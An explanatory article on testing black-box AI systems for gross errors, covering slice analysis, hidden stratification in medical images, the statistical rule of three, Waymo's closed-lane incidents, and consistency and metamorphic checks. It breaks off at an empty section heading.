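# Searching for Gross Errors in Black-Box AI Systems Before Deployment

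## What counts as a gross error in a black-box system?

AI systems that answer most questions correctly sometimes give an answer that no competent person would accept. In *The Model Says Walk* (2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues recount an example that spread across social media in February 2026. Someone told four chat assistants that a car needed washing and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. All four recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash to be washed. Opper then put the question once to each of 53 models (*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, 2026), and 42 answered "walk", including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which Opper counted among the top tier. When Opper repeated the question, only five models got it right every time.

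A gross error is an output so wrong that a competent person in the field would reject it at once. That person has to judge the output together with its input. "Walk" is good advice for someone who wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, a comparison case from Li and colleagues, but it would be a gross error if that person wanted to wash their car there. Scanning outputs for strange wording therefore cannot find such errors. A competent person's first reaction can also be mistaken, since some implausible outputs turn out to be right.

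### The term in measurement and in machine learning

The term "gross error" comes from measurement. JoVE's *Types of Errors*, a teaching page on laboratory work, lists three types of error, which are systematic, random and gross. A systematic error has a steady cause, such as a badly calibrated instrument, and recurs whenever someone repeats the measurement. Random errors scatter around the true value. Gross errors, which surveyors also call blunders, come from slips such as misreading a scale or writing down the wrong figure. NPTEL's *Gross Error*, a page of surveying notes, counts any reading more than 3.29 standard deviations from the mean as a gross error, which the surveyor discards. Normally distributed random error alone would put about one reading in a thousand that far from the mean.

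Lecture slides from An-Najah National University give an example that uses a slightly lower limit of three standard deviations. A surveyor measures one distance twelve times. Eleven readings lie between 58.77 and 58.85 metres, and one is 58.18. The mean is 58.75 and the standard deviation 0.18, so the limit is 0.54 metres. The odd reading differs from the mean by 0.57 metres, so it is rejected. Without it, the standard deviation falls to about 0.02 metres. The bad reading had raised the limit so much that it exceeded it by only 0.03 metres.

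This procedure needs many readings of the same quantity. But an AI system's output may be a paragraph, a diagnosis or a steering command, and there is often no mean for it to deviate from. A competent person's judgement therefore replaces the 3.29 limit.

An AI system can make the same gross error every time, so the surveyor's separation of blunders from systematic errors does not carry over either. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) put 544 elementary questions to 18 current models, six times each. Roughly half of the models' shortfall from perfect consistency came from questions that a model got wrong on all six runs, and the rest came from questions that it got wrong only on some runs. Researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic similarly divided the errors of reasoning models into a systematic part (bias) and an incoherent part (variance). The incoherent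 part made up more of the error as tasks got harder and the models' reasoning got longer. A gross error can therefore be systematic or random, and a tester who runs each input only once cannot tell which.

Machine-learning papers seldom use the surveyor's term "gross error" and instead refer to blind spots, failure modes or catastrophic failures. A blind spot is usually a region of inputs where a system does badly, a failure mode is a way of going wrong, and "catastrophic" often describes the consequences. The closest match in this literature may be "shock value", a rule that Kelly and colleagues used for choosing questions. It required that a failure on the question look absurd and out of keeping with everything else the model can do.

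### Size, implausibility, harm and frequency

The definition of a gross error includes only how large the error is and how implausible it looks to a competent person. Discussions of AI failures often confuse these properties with each other and with how much harm an error does and how often it occurs.

How large an error is depends on the task. Gizmodo reported that a tester asked ChatGPT's new voice model in July 2026 how many times the letter E appears in "seventeen", and it answered two. The answer is off by only two, but the word has only four Es, and anyone who can spell it will reject the answer. Many other failures on easy tasks are less obvious. In 40% of the cases that Kelly and colleagues examined, the model's answer was off by one or had a single wrong element, for example in a count of partly hidden objects. A person would have to recount to notice, and the human volunteers in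 that study typically needed about a minute per question. Such failures are elementary, and for some uses serious, but most are not gross errors.

An error in a draft police report from Utah was large and implausible but did no known harm. Several departments there have tried software that turns body-camera recordings into draft reports, and one draft stated that an officer had turned into a frog because the software had picked up dialogue from a film playing in the background. Accounts differ on the place and the film, but in both versions nobody believed the statement. In The Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025), the Heber City police chief attributes the incident to his son-in-law's department in West Jordan and says a Harry Potter film was on the television. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) places it in Heber City and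 identifies the film as *The Princess and the Frog*.

The same kind of software could also make a harmful error that looks plausible. David Ferguson, who directs an association of Utah defence lawyers, told The Park Record that accents and slang may cause transcription errors. If a draft turned a suspect's denial into an admission, the sentence would read like any other in a police report. Prosecutors usually rely on such reports, and the officer may later remember the draft's version instead of the event. This is not a gross error, and a search for gross errors would probably miss it.

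Axon's Draft One has a setting that deliberately puts obvious errors into every draft, so that officers have to read and correct the text before they can continue. The setting works because attentive readers notice implausible errors, but it offers much less assurance about plausible ones. An error's implausibility also protects people only if someone competent can review the output before it takes effect, which nobody can do with a steering command.

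Frequency is a separate matter, because it depends on which inputs one counts. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that contain a hidden impossibility, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, along with numbers that invite a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the 12 models they tested, spotted the impossibility and declined the task in 54.8% of cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%. They kept only requests that had already made a model fail, and they state that the collection exposes weaknesses and does not estimate how often these failures occur in everyday use, so a model could fail half of these requests and still make such errors very rarely in ordinary use.

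### Black boxes and the basic terms of testing

A black-box system is one that people can judge only by its inputs and outputs.

A system can be a black box because its owner withholds access. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (June 2026), Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute, points out that OpenAI's GPT-3 had about 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, but that the company has not revealed the sizes of its more recent models. Sometimes outsiders cannot tell which model produced an answer. According to an announcement quoted by Willison (2026), ChatGPT's voice model passes harder questions to another model in the background, and OpenAI plans to keep replacing that second model with newer ones. The system tested one month may therefore differ from the one in use the next.

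The other reason is complexity. Anyone can download an open-weight model and inspect every parameter, but billions of parameters do not give a person an explanation they can follow. Open weights let Li and colleagues read the exact probabilities of "walk" and "drive" in seven models as they varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Six of the seven preferred walking at short distances and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The need to have the car there made driving more likely at every distance, but it did not settle the decision. These probabilities are a far finer measurement than a list of right and wrong answers, but they still describe behaviour, and Li and colleagues make no claim about what the models compute internally.

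The study by Kelly and colleagues can illustrate the few terms that testers of black boxes share. A *test set* is a collection of cases with known answers that developers keep out of training and use to score a system. Here it is the 544 questions, 432 of which the researchers keep private so that future models cannot train on them. *Aggregate accuracy* is the share of test cases that a system gets right, or any other single average over a test set. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 97.8% on single tries.

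The *input distribution* is how often each kind of input occurs, in a test or in real use. The test and real-use distributions can differ widely, as they do in this study, because the researchers chose questions that earlier models had answered incorrectly. A *slice* is a group of cases that share a describable property, such as one scanner type or one question format. Averaged over the 18 models, accuracy was 98% on the slice of mathematical and rule-following questions and 83% on the slice about images, a difference that would not show in a single overall average. An *oracle* is whatever decides whether an output is wrong, such as an answer key, a rule, another system or an expert. Kelly and colleagues used an answer key and a language model that compared each response with it. A second model audited the failures and flagged about 3% of the answers marked wrong as possibly correct or defensible,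 so even a careful oracle can make mistakes.

### Why implausible errors are a problem for users

In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2025) argue that people learn where to check each other's work, but that this habit fails with AI. They write that human mistakes tend to come at the edge of a person's knowledge, in clusters, and more often when the person is tired. Someone who gets one calculus question wrong will probably get others wrong, and will often admit to not knowing. Institutions have built their safeguards around these patterns. For example, casinos rotate their dealers, and hospital staff count the instruments after an operation.

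Schneier and Sanders argue that language models spread their mistakes much more evenly across topics than people do. A model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats, and it expresses the same confidence whether it is right or wrong. So a user cannot infer from good answers about profit margins that the model will avoid basic errors about what money is. Schneier and Sanders acknowledge that people share some of this odd behavior. For example, rewording a question can change a model's answer, and pollsters see the same effect in people.

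Mitchell reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the skills of people and AI systems. In people, ability at one task often predicts ability at similar tasks. AI systems lack this regularity. They can perform excellently on some problems and fail surprisingly on others much like them, a pattern called "jagged intelligence". Her main example comes from a study by researchers at Apple. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The total is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. Adding irrelevant details like this made several models do dramatically worse.

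Newer results have weakened some of this evidence. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examined the Apple study's central claim, that models lose accuracy when problems are altered, and found a statistically significant effect in only 8 of 20 models. In several of those 8, larger numbers in the altered problems explained some or all of the drop. Models have also become better at trick questions. In mid-2026 the best model on SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 everyday-reasoning puzzles, scored 81.9%, just under the 83.7% scored by a group of nine people. By September Claude Fable 5.1 had passed the human score with 86.6%, according to the website Tabbit. School-level mathematics in text form is now nearly solved. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, GPT-6.2 Astra got 98.3% of the families of mathematical and rule-following questions right on all 16 tries.

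Their results also contradict the claim that AI mistakes do not cluster. About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. This is partly because 58% of the questions included images, but the models were also less accurate on those questions. People would not expect the errors to cluster there, because human volunteers did best on the visual questions and worst on logic and mathematics. Across 19 types of question, human and model accuracy were negatively correlated (−0.64). Users who check an AI system's work on the tasks they would find hard will therefore tend to check where it makes fewer errors.

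Mitchell's point about similar tasks has held up better. Kelly and colleagues grouped their questions into families of four close variants and found that a model's failure on one variant only weakly predicted failure on the others. Each of the 12 strongest models failed on just one variant in most of the families where it failed at all.

How often models show doubt when they fail now depends on which company made them. Anthropic's models hedged or offered alternatives in 39% of their failed cases, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. A second AI judge put Anthropic's share at 26%, but the order of the three companies stayed the same. Kelly and colleagues did not count hedges in correct answers, so it remains unclear whether users can judge the risk of an error from a hedge.

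## Why can a system with high accuracy still make gross errors?

Aggregate accuracy doesn't show how wrong each error is or which kinds of input the errors are concentrated in. It also doesn't measure performance on kinds of input missing from the test set.

### How wrong each error is

Suppose two systems read handwritten prescriptions and output the dose in milligrams. A developer tests both on the same 10,000 prescriptions, all for 100 mg of one drug. Each system reads 9,900 correctly, so both are 99% accurate. The first system's 100 errors are all near misses of 105 mg. The second system makes the same near miss 95 times, but in the other five cases it misplaces the decimal point and outputs 1,000 mg, which a pharmacist would reject at once. The two systems have the same accuracy because an output of 105 mg and an output of 1,000 mg each count as one error. If real prescriptions resemble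 the tested ones, the second system will make about 500 tenfold errors in a million readings.

A different average may help a little. The mean size of the error is 0.05 mg for the first system and 0.5 mg for the second. Half a milligram still looks harmless on a dose of 100 mg, and a system that was off by half a milligram every time would have the same mean. Squaring the errors before averaging gives the large ones more weight. The root-mean-square error, which is the square root of that average, is 0.5 mg for the first system and about 20 mg for the second, and a tester who sees a gap that wide should look at individual cases. But this works only for outputs on a numerical scale, and answers such as "walk" and "drive" have no numerical distance between them.

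Averages over many tasks have a similar weakness. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, *Science*, 2023) gives the example of BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, whose leaderboard combines the results into one score. A simple average gives a task about sports as much weight as one about cause and effect. Researchers seldom explain how they combine results, although the method strongly affects which system looks best.

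### Where the errors gather

Overall accuracy is the average of the accuracy on each slice, weighted by the slice's share of the test set. A slice that makes up 1% of the cases can therefore lower the overall score by at most one percentage point, even if the system fails on every case in it. If all 100 of the first prescription reader's errors came from a clinic that supplied 200 of the prescriptions, the system would misread half of that clinic's prescriptions and still score 99%.

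Burnell and colleagues describe a real system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. It was wrong about 34.5% of women with darker skin but only 0.8% of men with lighter skin. They also cite a breast-cancer screening system that did better overall than six radiologists. A breakdown of its errors showed that it had missed some cancers that all six found, and its developers could not easily explain why. Those misses come close to the definition of a gross error, since every expert who looked at the images disagreed with the system.

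Outsiders can produce such breakdowns only if they have the result for each test case, and developers rarely publish these. Burnell and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. They recommend that developers break results down by any feature likely to affect performance and publish a description and the outcome of every test case. Outsiders could then check slices the developers had not considered.

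### Hidden stratification in medical images

A breakdown by slice also requires a record of which slice each case belongs to. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied the effects of lacking such a record in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They use the term "hidden stratification" for data that contain unrecognised subsets of cases, and a model may do much worse on some of these subsets. They warn that the weak subset may contain the patients most at risk, because serious diseases tend to be less common than mild ones.

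Their most worrying result concerns pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung and can make it collapse. They took an existing model for a public collection of 112,120 chest x-rays, and a radiologist reviewed the cases it got wrong. Many of the pneumothoraces it missed were in images without a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then sorted the pneumothorax cases in the test set by whether a drain was visible, and the team scored the model on each group separately.

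The score was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen image with the condition above a randomly chosen image without it. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected those cases. But patients with a drain are already being treated, while an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, so the model did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis. It seems to have relied partly on signs of the treatment.

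The team also examined a model that detects hip fractures. Its AUC was 0.994, and it caught 98.1% of 643 fractures. But it caught only 91.1% of fractures through the neck of the thigh bone and 90.0% of those that a radiologist described as subtle. Neck fractures made up 13% of the total but, by these figures, about seven of the twelve the model missed. Both gaps were statistically significant, although they are based on only a few patients.

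A weak slice does not always matter. On limb x-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal", another model had an AUC of 0.91 overall and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues think this gap is unlikely to affect patients, because the disease is rarely urgent or unexpected. A low score also does not prove that the errors in a slice are gross. A small pneumothorax can be so hard to see that a competent radiologist might miss it too, so someone has to look at the individual images. According to *AI without representation is just inequity at scale*, the AUC summarises performance over every possible threshold for raising an alarm, but a clinic uses one threshold, and the AUC does not show which patients the system misses at that setting.

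Hidden stratification is still a problem in 2026. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) explains that developers often lack the information needed to separate the failing cases from the rest. For example, hospitals may record a patient's age and sex but omit properties of the image itself, so a breakdown by recorded attributes cannot reveal failures those properties cause, according to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026).

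Recorded attributes can also mislead because they overlap, so a tester who looks at one at a time can blame the wrong one for a model's errors. In mammography, *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* found that models were more likely to miss abnormal regions with architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue. This held after the researchers accounted for breast density, race and age. Neither density nor race was significantly associated with missed cases.

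### What the test set never contained

Some inputs are missing from a test because nobody thought to include them. Developers often collect a large dataset and set aside a random part of it for testing. Burnell and colleagues point out that such a test may not cover every relevant situation, because it shares the gaps and quirks of the training data. They mention an image classifier that was excellent at labelling pictures as "ship" or "horse" but relied on the background or on watermarks naming the picture's source. A test set with the same backgrounds and watermarks would not expose this, because the classifier would fail only on pictures without them.

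Other inputs are missing because they are rare. Suppose that a system fails on one input in 20,000, and that a developer tests it on 2,000 inputs drawn at random from real use. Each input has a chance of 1 − 1/20,000 of not triggering the failure. The chance that none of the 2,000 triggers it is

(1 − 1/20,000)^2,000 ≈ 0.905.

If a system makes a gross error on one input in 20,000, a test of 2,000 random inputs will miss the error about 90% of the time. In a million uses, the error will occur about 50 times on average. Even if the test catches it once, accuracy falls by only 0.05 percentage points. For a system that is about 99% accurate, the score typically varies by about four times that much from one random test set of this size to another.

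A developer who sees no failures can still work out how high the failure rate might be. If the rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

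*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the statistical rule of three, if a system passes all 2,000 test cases, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/2,000, or one failure in 667 uses, at 95% confidence. The result is compatible with up to 1,500 failures in a million uses, 30 times the 50 that the system in this example would produce. To bring the limit down to one in 20,000, the developer would need 60,000 tests without a failure. A system that fails once in 20,000 inputs would have a 5% chance of passing them all.

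The rule assumes that the test cases are independent and that they come from the same input distribution as real use. Real test sets often violate the first assumption. The chest x-ray collection that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used has 112,120 images from only 30,805 patients, an average of between three and four each. A tester who took 2,000 images from it patient by patient would cover only about 550 people, so the limit for a clean result should be correspondingly higher. The second assumption is harder to check. If the test set excludes a kind of input, clean results can't set a limit on how often the system fails on that kind, however many there are.

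### Waymo's robotaxis in November 2026

The robotaxi company Waymo has a very good average safety record, but its cars have repeatedly made mistakes that a competent driver would recognise at once.

The average comes from Waymo's own analysis of 271.3 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver in five metropolitan areas, up to June 2026. The cars were in 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. This is a reduction of 82%, or 841 fewer crashes in total. For crashes that caused serious injury or death, the reduction was 95%. Waymo has an obvious interest in these figures, but a smaller independent study also found that its cars crashed less often than human drivers. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US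 insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles. It counted only crashes serious enough that a driver would probably have to report them to the police. Waymo had 1.28 of these per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). In a separate incident in San Francisco, a Waymo drove briefly onto the shoulder to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic, before the police blocked its way (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their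 operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

Waymo cars had made similar errors before, entering freeway construction zones at least 13 times in April and May, according to ABC7 News' *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). Waymo stopped its freeway service, made changes and gradually resumed the service from late July. Rivers reports that the documents for a new recall list eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. Waymo said that none of these led to a collision or an injury, and that it was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). US regulators are also looking into many cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses.

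Entries into closed lanes are rare compared with the distance the cars drive. Waymo said in an earlier safety update that its cars drove more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, the 11 incidents of October and early November occurred over roughly 23 million miles, or about one every 2 million miles. A test drive of 100,000 miles on the same mix of roads would have had about a 95% chance of including no such incident. The rate per freeway mile must be higher, because the cars probably do most of their driving on other roads.

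Waymo's average could not have revealed the problem even if the incidents had been more frequent, because the analysis counts only crashes. A car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anything adds nothing to the total, although NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the filing for the earlier recall, notes that driving at speed in such a zone makes a collision more likely. The analysis also compares Waymo with human drivers only on surface streets, because the company has too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison, and little snow falls in the five areas it covers. The 82% therefore does not apply to freeways or to winter driving in colder cities.

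Waymo acknowledges that the analysis does not determine whether its cars are safe enough. It decides that in a separate review before each software release. Waymo also pools results from many software versions to have enough miles. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that this pooling makes it difficult to draw firm conclusions, because today's cars may differ from the ones that drove many of those miles.

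Even a total of 271 million miles can leave too little data on some cities. In the Atlanta area, Waymo cars drove 8.6 million miles without a crash that caused serious injury or death. By the rule of three, the true rate of such crashes could still be as high as 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human rate of 0.22. In Los Angeles, Waymo cars drove 67.1 million miles, also without such a crash. The upper limit there is 0.045, well below the human rate of 0.15. The absence of these crashes is therefore good evidence of an improvement over human drivers in Los Angeles, but weak evidence of one in Atlanta.

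### What a targeted search cannot measure

Averages are still necessary, as the Waymo case shows. The closed-lane incidents injured nobody, while the lower crash rate on surface streets corresponds to hundreds fewer injury-causing crashes. Anyone who judged the cars only by their strangest mistakes would probably underrate them. Waymo's comparison also does not include how often people drive into closed lanes, so the incidents do not show that its cars are worse at this than human drivers.

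A targeted search cannot measure a system's average accuracy, because it deliberately picks or creates inputs that are likely to make the system fail. Accuracy can depend heavily on which cases are tested. The same face classifier would score about 65.5% on a test with only darker-skinned women and 99.2% on one with only lighter-skinned men.

Suppose a tester stages 500 construction closures in a simulator and the car enters the closed lane in 50 of them, a failure rate of 10%. If cars meet a closure on one trip in 1,000, and the staged closures are typical of real ones, that means one such failure in 10,000 trips. Testers often don't know how common closures are or whether the staged ones are typical. A tester who keeps moving the cones until the car makes a mistake could push the rate to 50% without learning anything new about ordinary trips. The tester also learns nothing about failures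 unrelated to construction. Some sampling methods can correct part of this bias, but only if the tester knows how much more often each kind of input appears in the test than in real use.

The bias can also make comparisons between systems unfair. If testers collect inputs on which one system failed and then try them on a competitor, the first system will almost certainly look worse, even if the competitor fails just as often on other inputs.

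Burnell and colleagues also warn that small slices can produce patterns that are only chance. A tester who compares 100 slices at the usual 5% significance level should expect about five to stand out even if the system performs equally well on all of them. Burnell and colleagues advise testers to choose the important features in advance where possible and to correct for the number of comparisons. Labelling every case by its features also takes time and expertise, so they suggest weighing that effort against the harm a failure could do.

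An accuracy test on a representative sample estimates how often a system is wrong in ordinary use. A targeted search can show that it makes a particular gross error, and under what conditions. One confirmed case refutes the claim that the system never makes that error, however high its average accuracy is.

| | Aggregate accuracy testing | Targeted search |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Estimate how often the system is right in ordinary use | Find inputs that lead to gross errors |
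| Choice of cases | A random sample that should match real use | Cases that testers expect to cause a failure |
| Result | An average with a margin of error | Specific failures and the conditions in which they occurred |
| Typical misuse | Taking a high score as proof that there are no gross errors | Quoting the share of failed cases as the error rate in use |

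## How can a tester recognise a gross error without an answer key?

A targeted search can create thousands of new inputs that have no recorded correct answers. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, point out that researchers had spent nearly four decades on generating test inputs automatically but had paid much less attention to checking the outputs. Without an automatic oracle, a person has to check every output, which soon becomes impractical for language models. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, notes that failures can be so rare that a tester may need millions of inputs, and that the people labelling the outputs may disagree about what counts as correct.

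To report a gross error, a tester only has to show that the output cannot be right. A pharmacist, for example, can reject a dose of minus 20 mg without working out the best dose for the patient. The tester therefore does not need an ideal oracle, which would accept every right output and reject every wrong one. Barr and colleagues note that real oracles cannot generally do both.

### Limits and known directions of effect

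The easiest oracle to apply is a list of limits that no right answer can cross. A probability has to lie between 0 and 1, and a dose cannot exceed the maximum for the drug. A program that crashes has failed, whatever it was supposed to compute. Other limits come from knowledge of the subject. The bacterium *E. coli* does not make the molecule mycothiol, so a model that predicts that an *E. coli* protein makes it must be wrong. A computer can apply such rules to every output with very little computation, but they miss any wrong answer that stays within the limits. For example, if a drug's maximum dose is 1,000 mg, the rule accepts 900 mg for a patient who needs 90 mg.

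Testers often know which way an answer should move even when they do not know the answer. The men's 100-metre world record cannot get slower over time, so a system that forecasts a slower record for 2032 than for 2028 has made at least one error. *Testing Framework for Black-box AI Models* (Aggarwal, Shaikh and colleagues, 2021) describes an IBM tool with several such rules. For example, if a tester shifts a time series far outside the range of the training data, the forecasting error should grow sharply, and the tool reports a failure if it does not. Rules about direction are a simple form of consistency check and need at least two outputs.

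### The logic of a consistency check

A consistency check tests whether outputs for related inputs can all be true. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, put the idea in a general form. Let *f* be the system, and let *x* and *x′* be two inputs whose true answers are *y* and *y′*. The tester needs a relation *R* between inputs and a relation *S* between answers such that

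*R*(*x*, *x′*) ⇒ *S*(*y*, *y′*).

If *R* holds for the two inputs but *S* does not hold for the outputs *f*(*x*) and *f*(*x′*), at least one output is wrong. The tester does not need to know *y* or *y′*. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing and call the rule a metamorphic relation. Terragni traces the method to a 1998 report by T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu. Its main advantage is that a tester can write the rule once and have a program apply it to any number of inputs.

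Take a system that recommends the daily dose of a drug that the kidneys clear from the body. When the kidneys work less well, the drug stays in the blood for longer, so the dose should not rise as kidney function falls. Here *R* means that *x′* describes the same patient as *x* but with poorer kidney function, and *S* means that *y′* ≤ *y*. A tester takes one patient's record, changes only the kidney function, and gets these recommendations:

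| Kidney function (mL/min) | 90 | 60 | 45 | 30 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended dose (mg) | 800 | 500 | 400 | 750 | 200 |

The dose of 750 mg at 30 mL/min is higher than the doses at 45 and at 60, so the pairs (30, 45) and (30, 60) both violate *S*. Neither pair alone shows which of its two doses is wrong, but only removing the dose at 30 leaves the other four in the right order. An error at 30 is therefore the simplest explanation, although errors at both 45 and 60 could produce the same pattern.

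A violation also sets a minimum size for the error. Let *x* be the patient at 45 mL/min and *x′* the patient at 30. The rise in the recommended dose is

*f*(*x′*) − *f*(*x*) = [*f*(*x′*) − *y′*] + [*y′* − *y*] + [*y* − *f*(*x*)] = 350 mg.

The middle term is the true change in dose, which is zero or negative. The other two terms are the errors in the two recommendations, so together they must total at least 350 mg, and at least one of them must be 175 mg or more. A tester looking only for gross errors can ignore a rise of a few milligrams, which rounding to whole tablets might cause, and report only large rises.

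The check misses any error that keeps the doses in order. A system that recommended ten times the right dose to everyone would pass, and so would one that recommended 500 mg to every patient. Checking doses against a maximum would expose the tenfold error, which is a good reason to combine the two methods.

### Chess engines, forecasts and bail decisions

Fluri and colleagues tried consistency checks on three tasks in which people cannot easily judge a single output. The first was chess, using the engine Leela Chess Zero. It plays far better than any person, so no expert can tell whether its score for a position is right. But even a beginner knows that some changes do not affect who should win, such as swapping the two sides' positions or playing the only legal move. Rotating the board also makes no difference if there are no pawns and no castling. The researchers tested 400,000 positions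 from recorded games and 200,000 artificial positions without pawns.

Leela scores a position from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and its scores were nearly always consistent. Scores for equivalent boards differed by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of the artificial positions, or about 180 of them, and after 0.01% of forced moves. In each of those pairs, at least one score must have been off by more than 0.25. Rotating or mirroring the board changed the estimated chance of winning by up to 69 percentage points. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move, but after that move its estimate fell to 0%. Searching eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

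For the forecasting task, the researchers used 380 questions about future events, with variants that tested four rules. They took most of the questions from an existing collection and created the rest, partly using GPT-4. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo, strong violations | GPT-4, strong violations |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
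| Rewording a question does not change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise (or only fall) do so | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Language models give somewhat different answers each time, which could explain some violations. The researchers therefore asked the same question four times without rewording it, and found that randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations.

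The third task was legal judgment. The researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 suspects and asked whether each should get bail. They also made ten altered versions of each record, some better and some worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail to the original suspect but granted it when the criminal record was made worse. A tester can see that something is wrong there without knowing the right bail decision.

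These language models are now old, but newer forecasters break the same rules. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested a forecaster based on GPT-5.1 that could search the news. Its forecasts for related events still contradicted each other, so the researchers trained a smaller model to reconcile them using the forecaster's written reasoning. This reduced the measured violations by 82–90% and improved the Brier score, the mean squared error of the forecast probabilities, by 9.3%. A language model without this training removed every violation but made the forecasts less accurate, with a Brier score 4% worse than the original forecaster's.

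Inconsistency is still a useful warning sign. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) applied ten rules to a range of models and found that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The correlation was above 0.9 for some rules but weak for others. They then built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to satisfy chosen rules. It became more consistent on those rules but not on others, and its forecasts were no more accurate. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training a small model to forecast reduced most violations but increased violations of the rule about opposites by 37% on one measure and 46% on another. A tester should therefore keep some rules secret from the developer, who could otherwise tune the system to satisfy them without making it more accurate.

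Rules about language are looser than the rules of chess and probability, and they cause more false alarms. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran about 561,000 tests on three models, using 36 relations such as "a paraphrase should get the same answer". The outputs violated the relation in 18% of tests. The researchers checked more than 900 violations by hand, and only 62% were real errors. The most common cause of false alarms was a change to the input that altered its meaning too much or too little. In one case, the program that added spelling mistakes changed "capital" to "apitpul" in the question "What is the capital of Chile?"

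Cho and colleagues also had an answer key, so they could see what the checks missed. In about 27% of tests, the model's original answer was wrong but the check passed, while in only about 10% the original answer was wrong and the check failed. A typical relation therefore missed nearly three quarters of the wrong answers, often because the model made a similar mistake on both inputs.

### Comparison with other systems

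If two systems answer the same question differently and only one answer can be right, at least one system is wrong. A tester can therefore look for errors by comparing the system with a second one, which can be very simple. For example, a hospital could compare a complex dose recommender with a short formula based on weight and kidney function. The formula will be slightly wrong for many patients, but it is good enough to show that a recommendation five times as high needs an explanation. It will also raise false alarms about unusual patients, for whom the complex system may be right to recommend a different dose.

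Testers can also check several complex systems against each other. The search tool DeepXplore, for example, looks for inputs on which neural networks disagree. Disagreements also give a minimum number of errors. If two systems give different yes-or-no answers in 30 of 100 cases, exactly one is wrong in each of the 30, so at least one system made 15 or more errors. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) proposes using this kind of logic to assess AI judges without an answer key.

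Agreement between systems is much weaker evidence, because they can share an error. In Opper's car-wash test, a majority vote among the models would have chosen the gross error over the right answer.

### Expert review and the enzyme predictions

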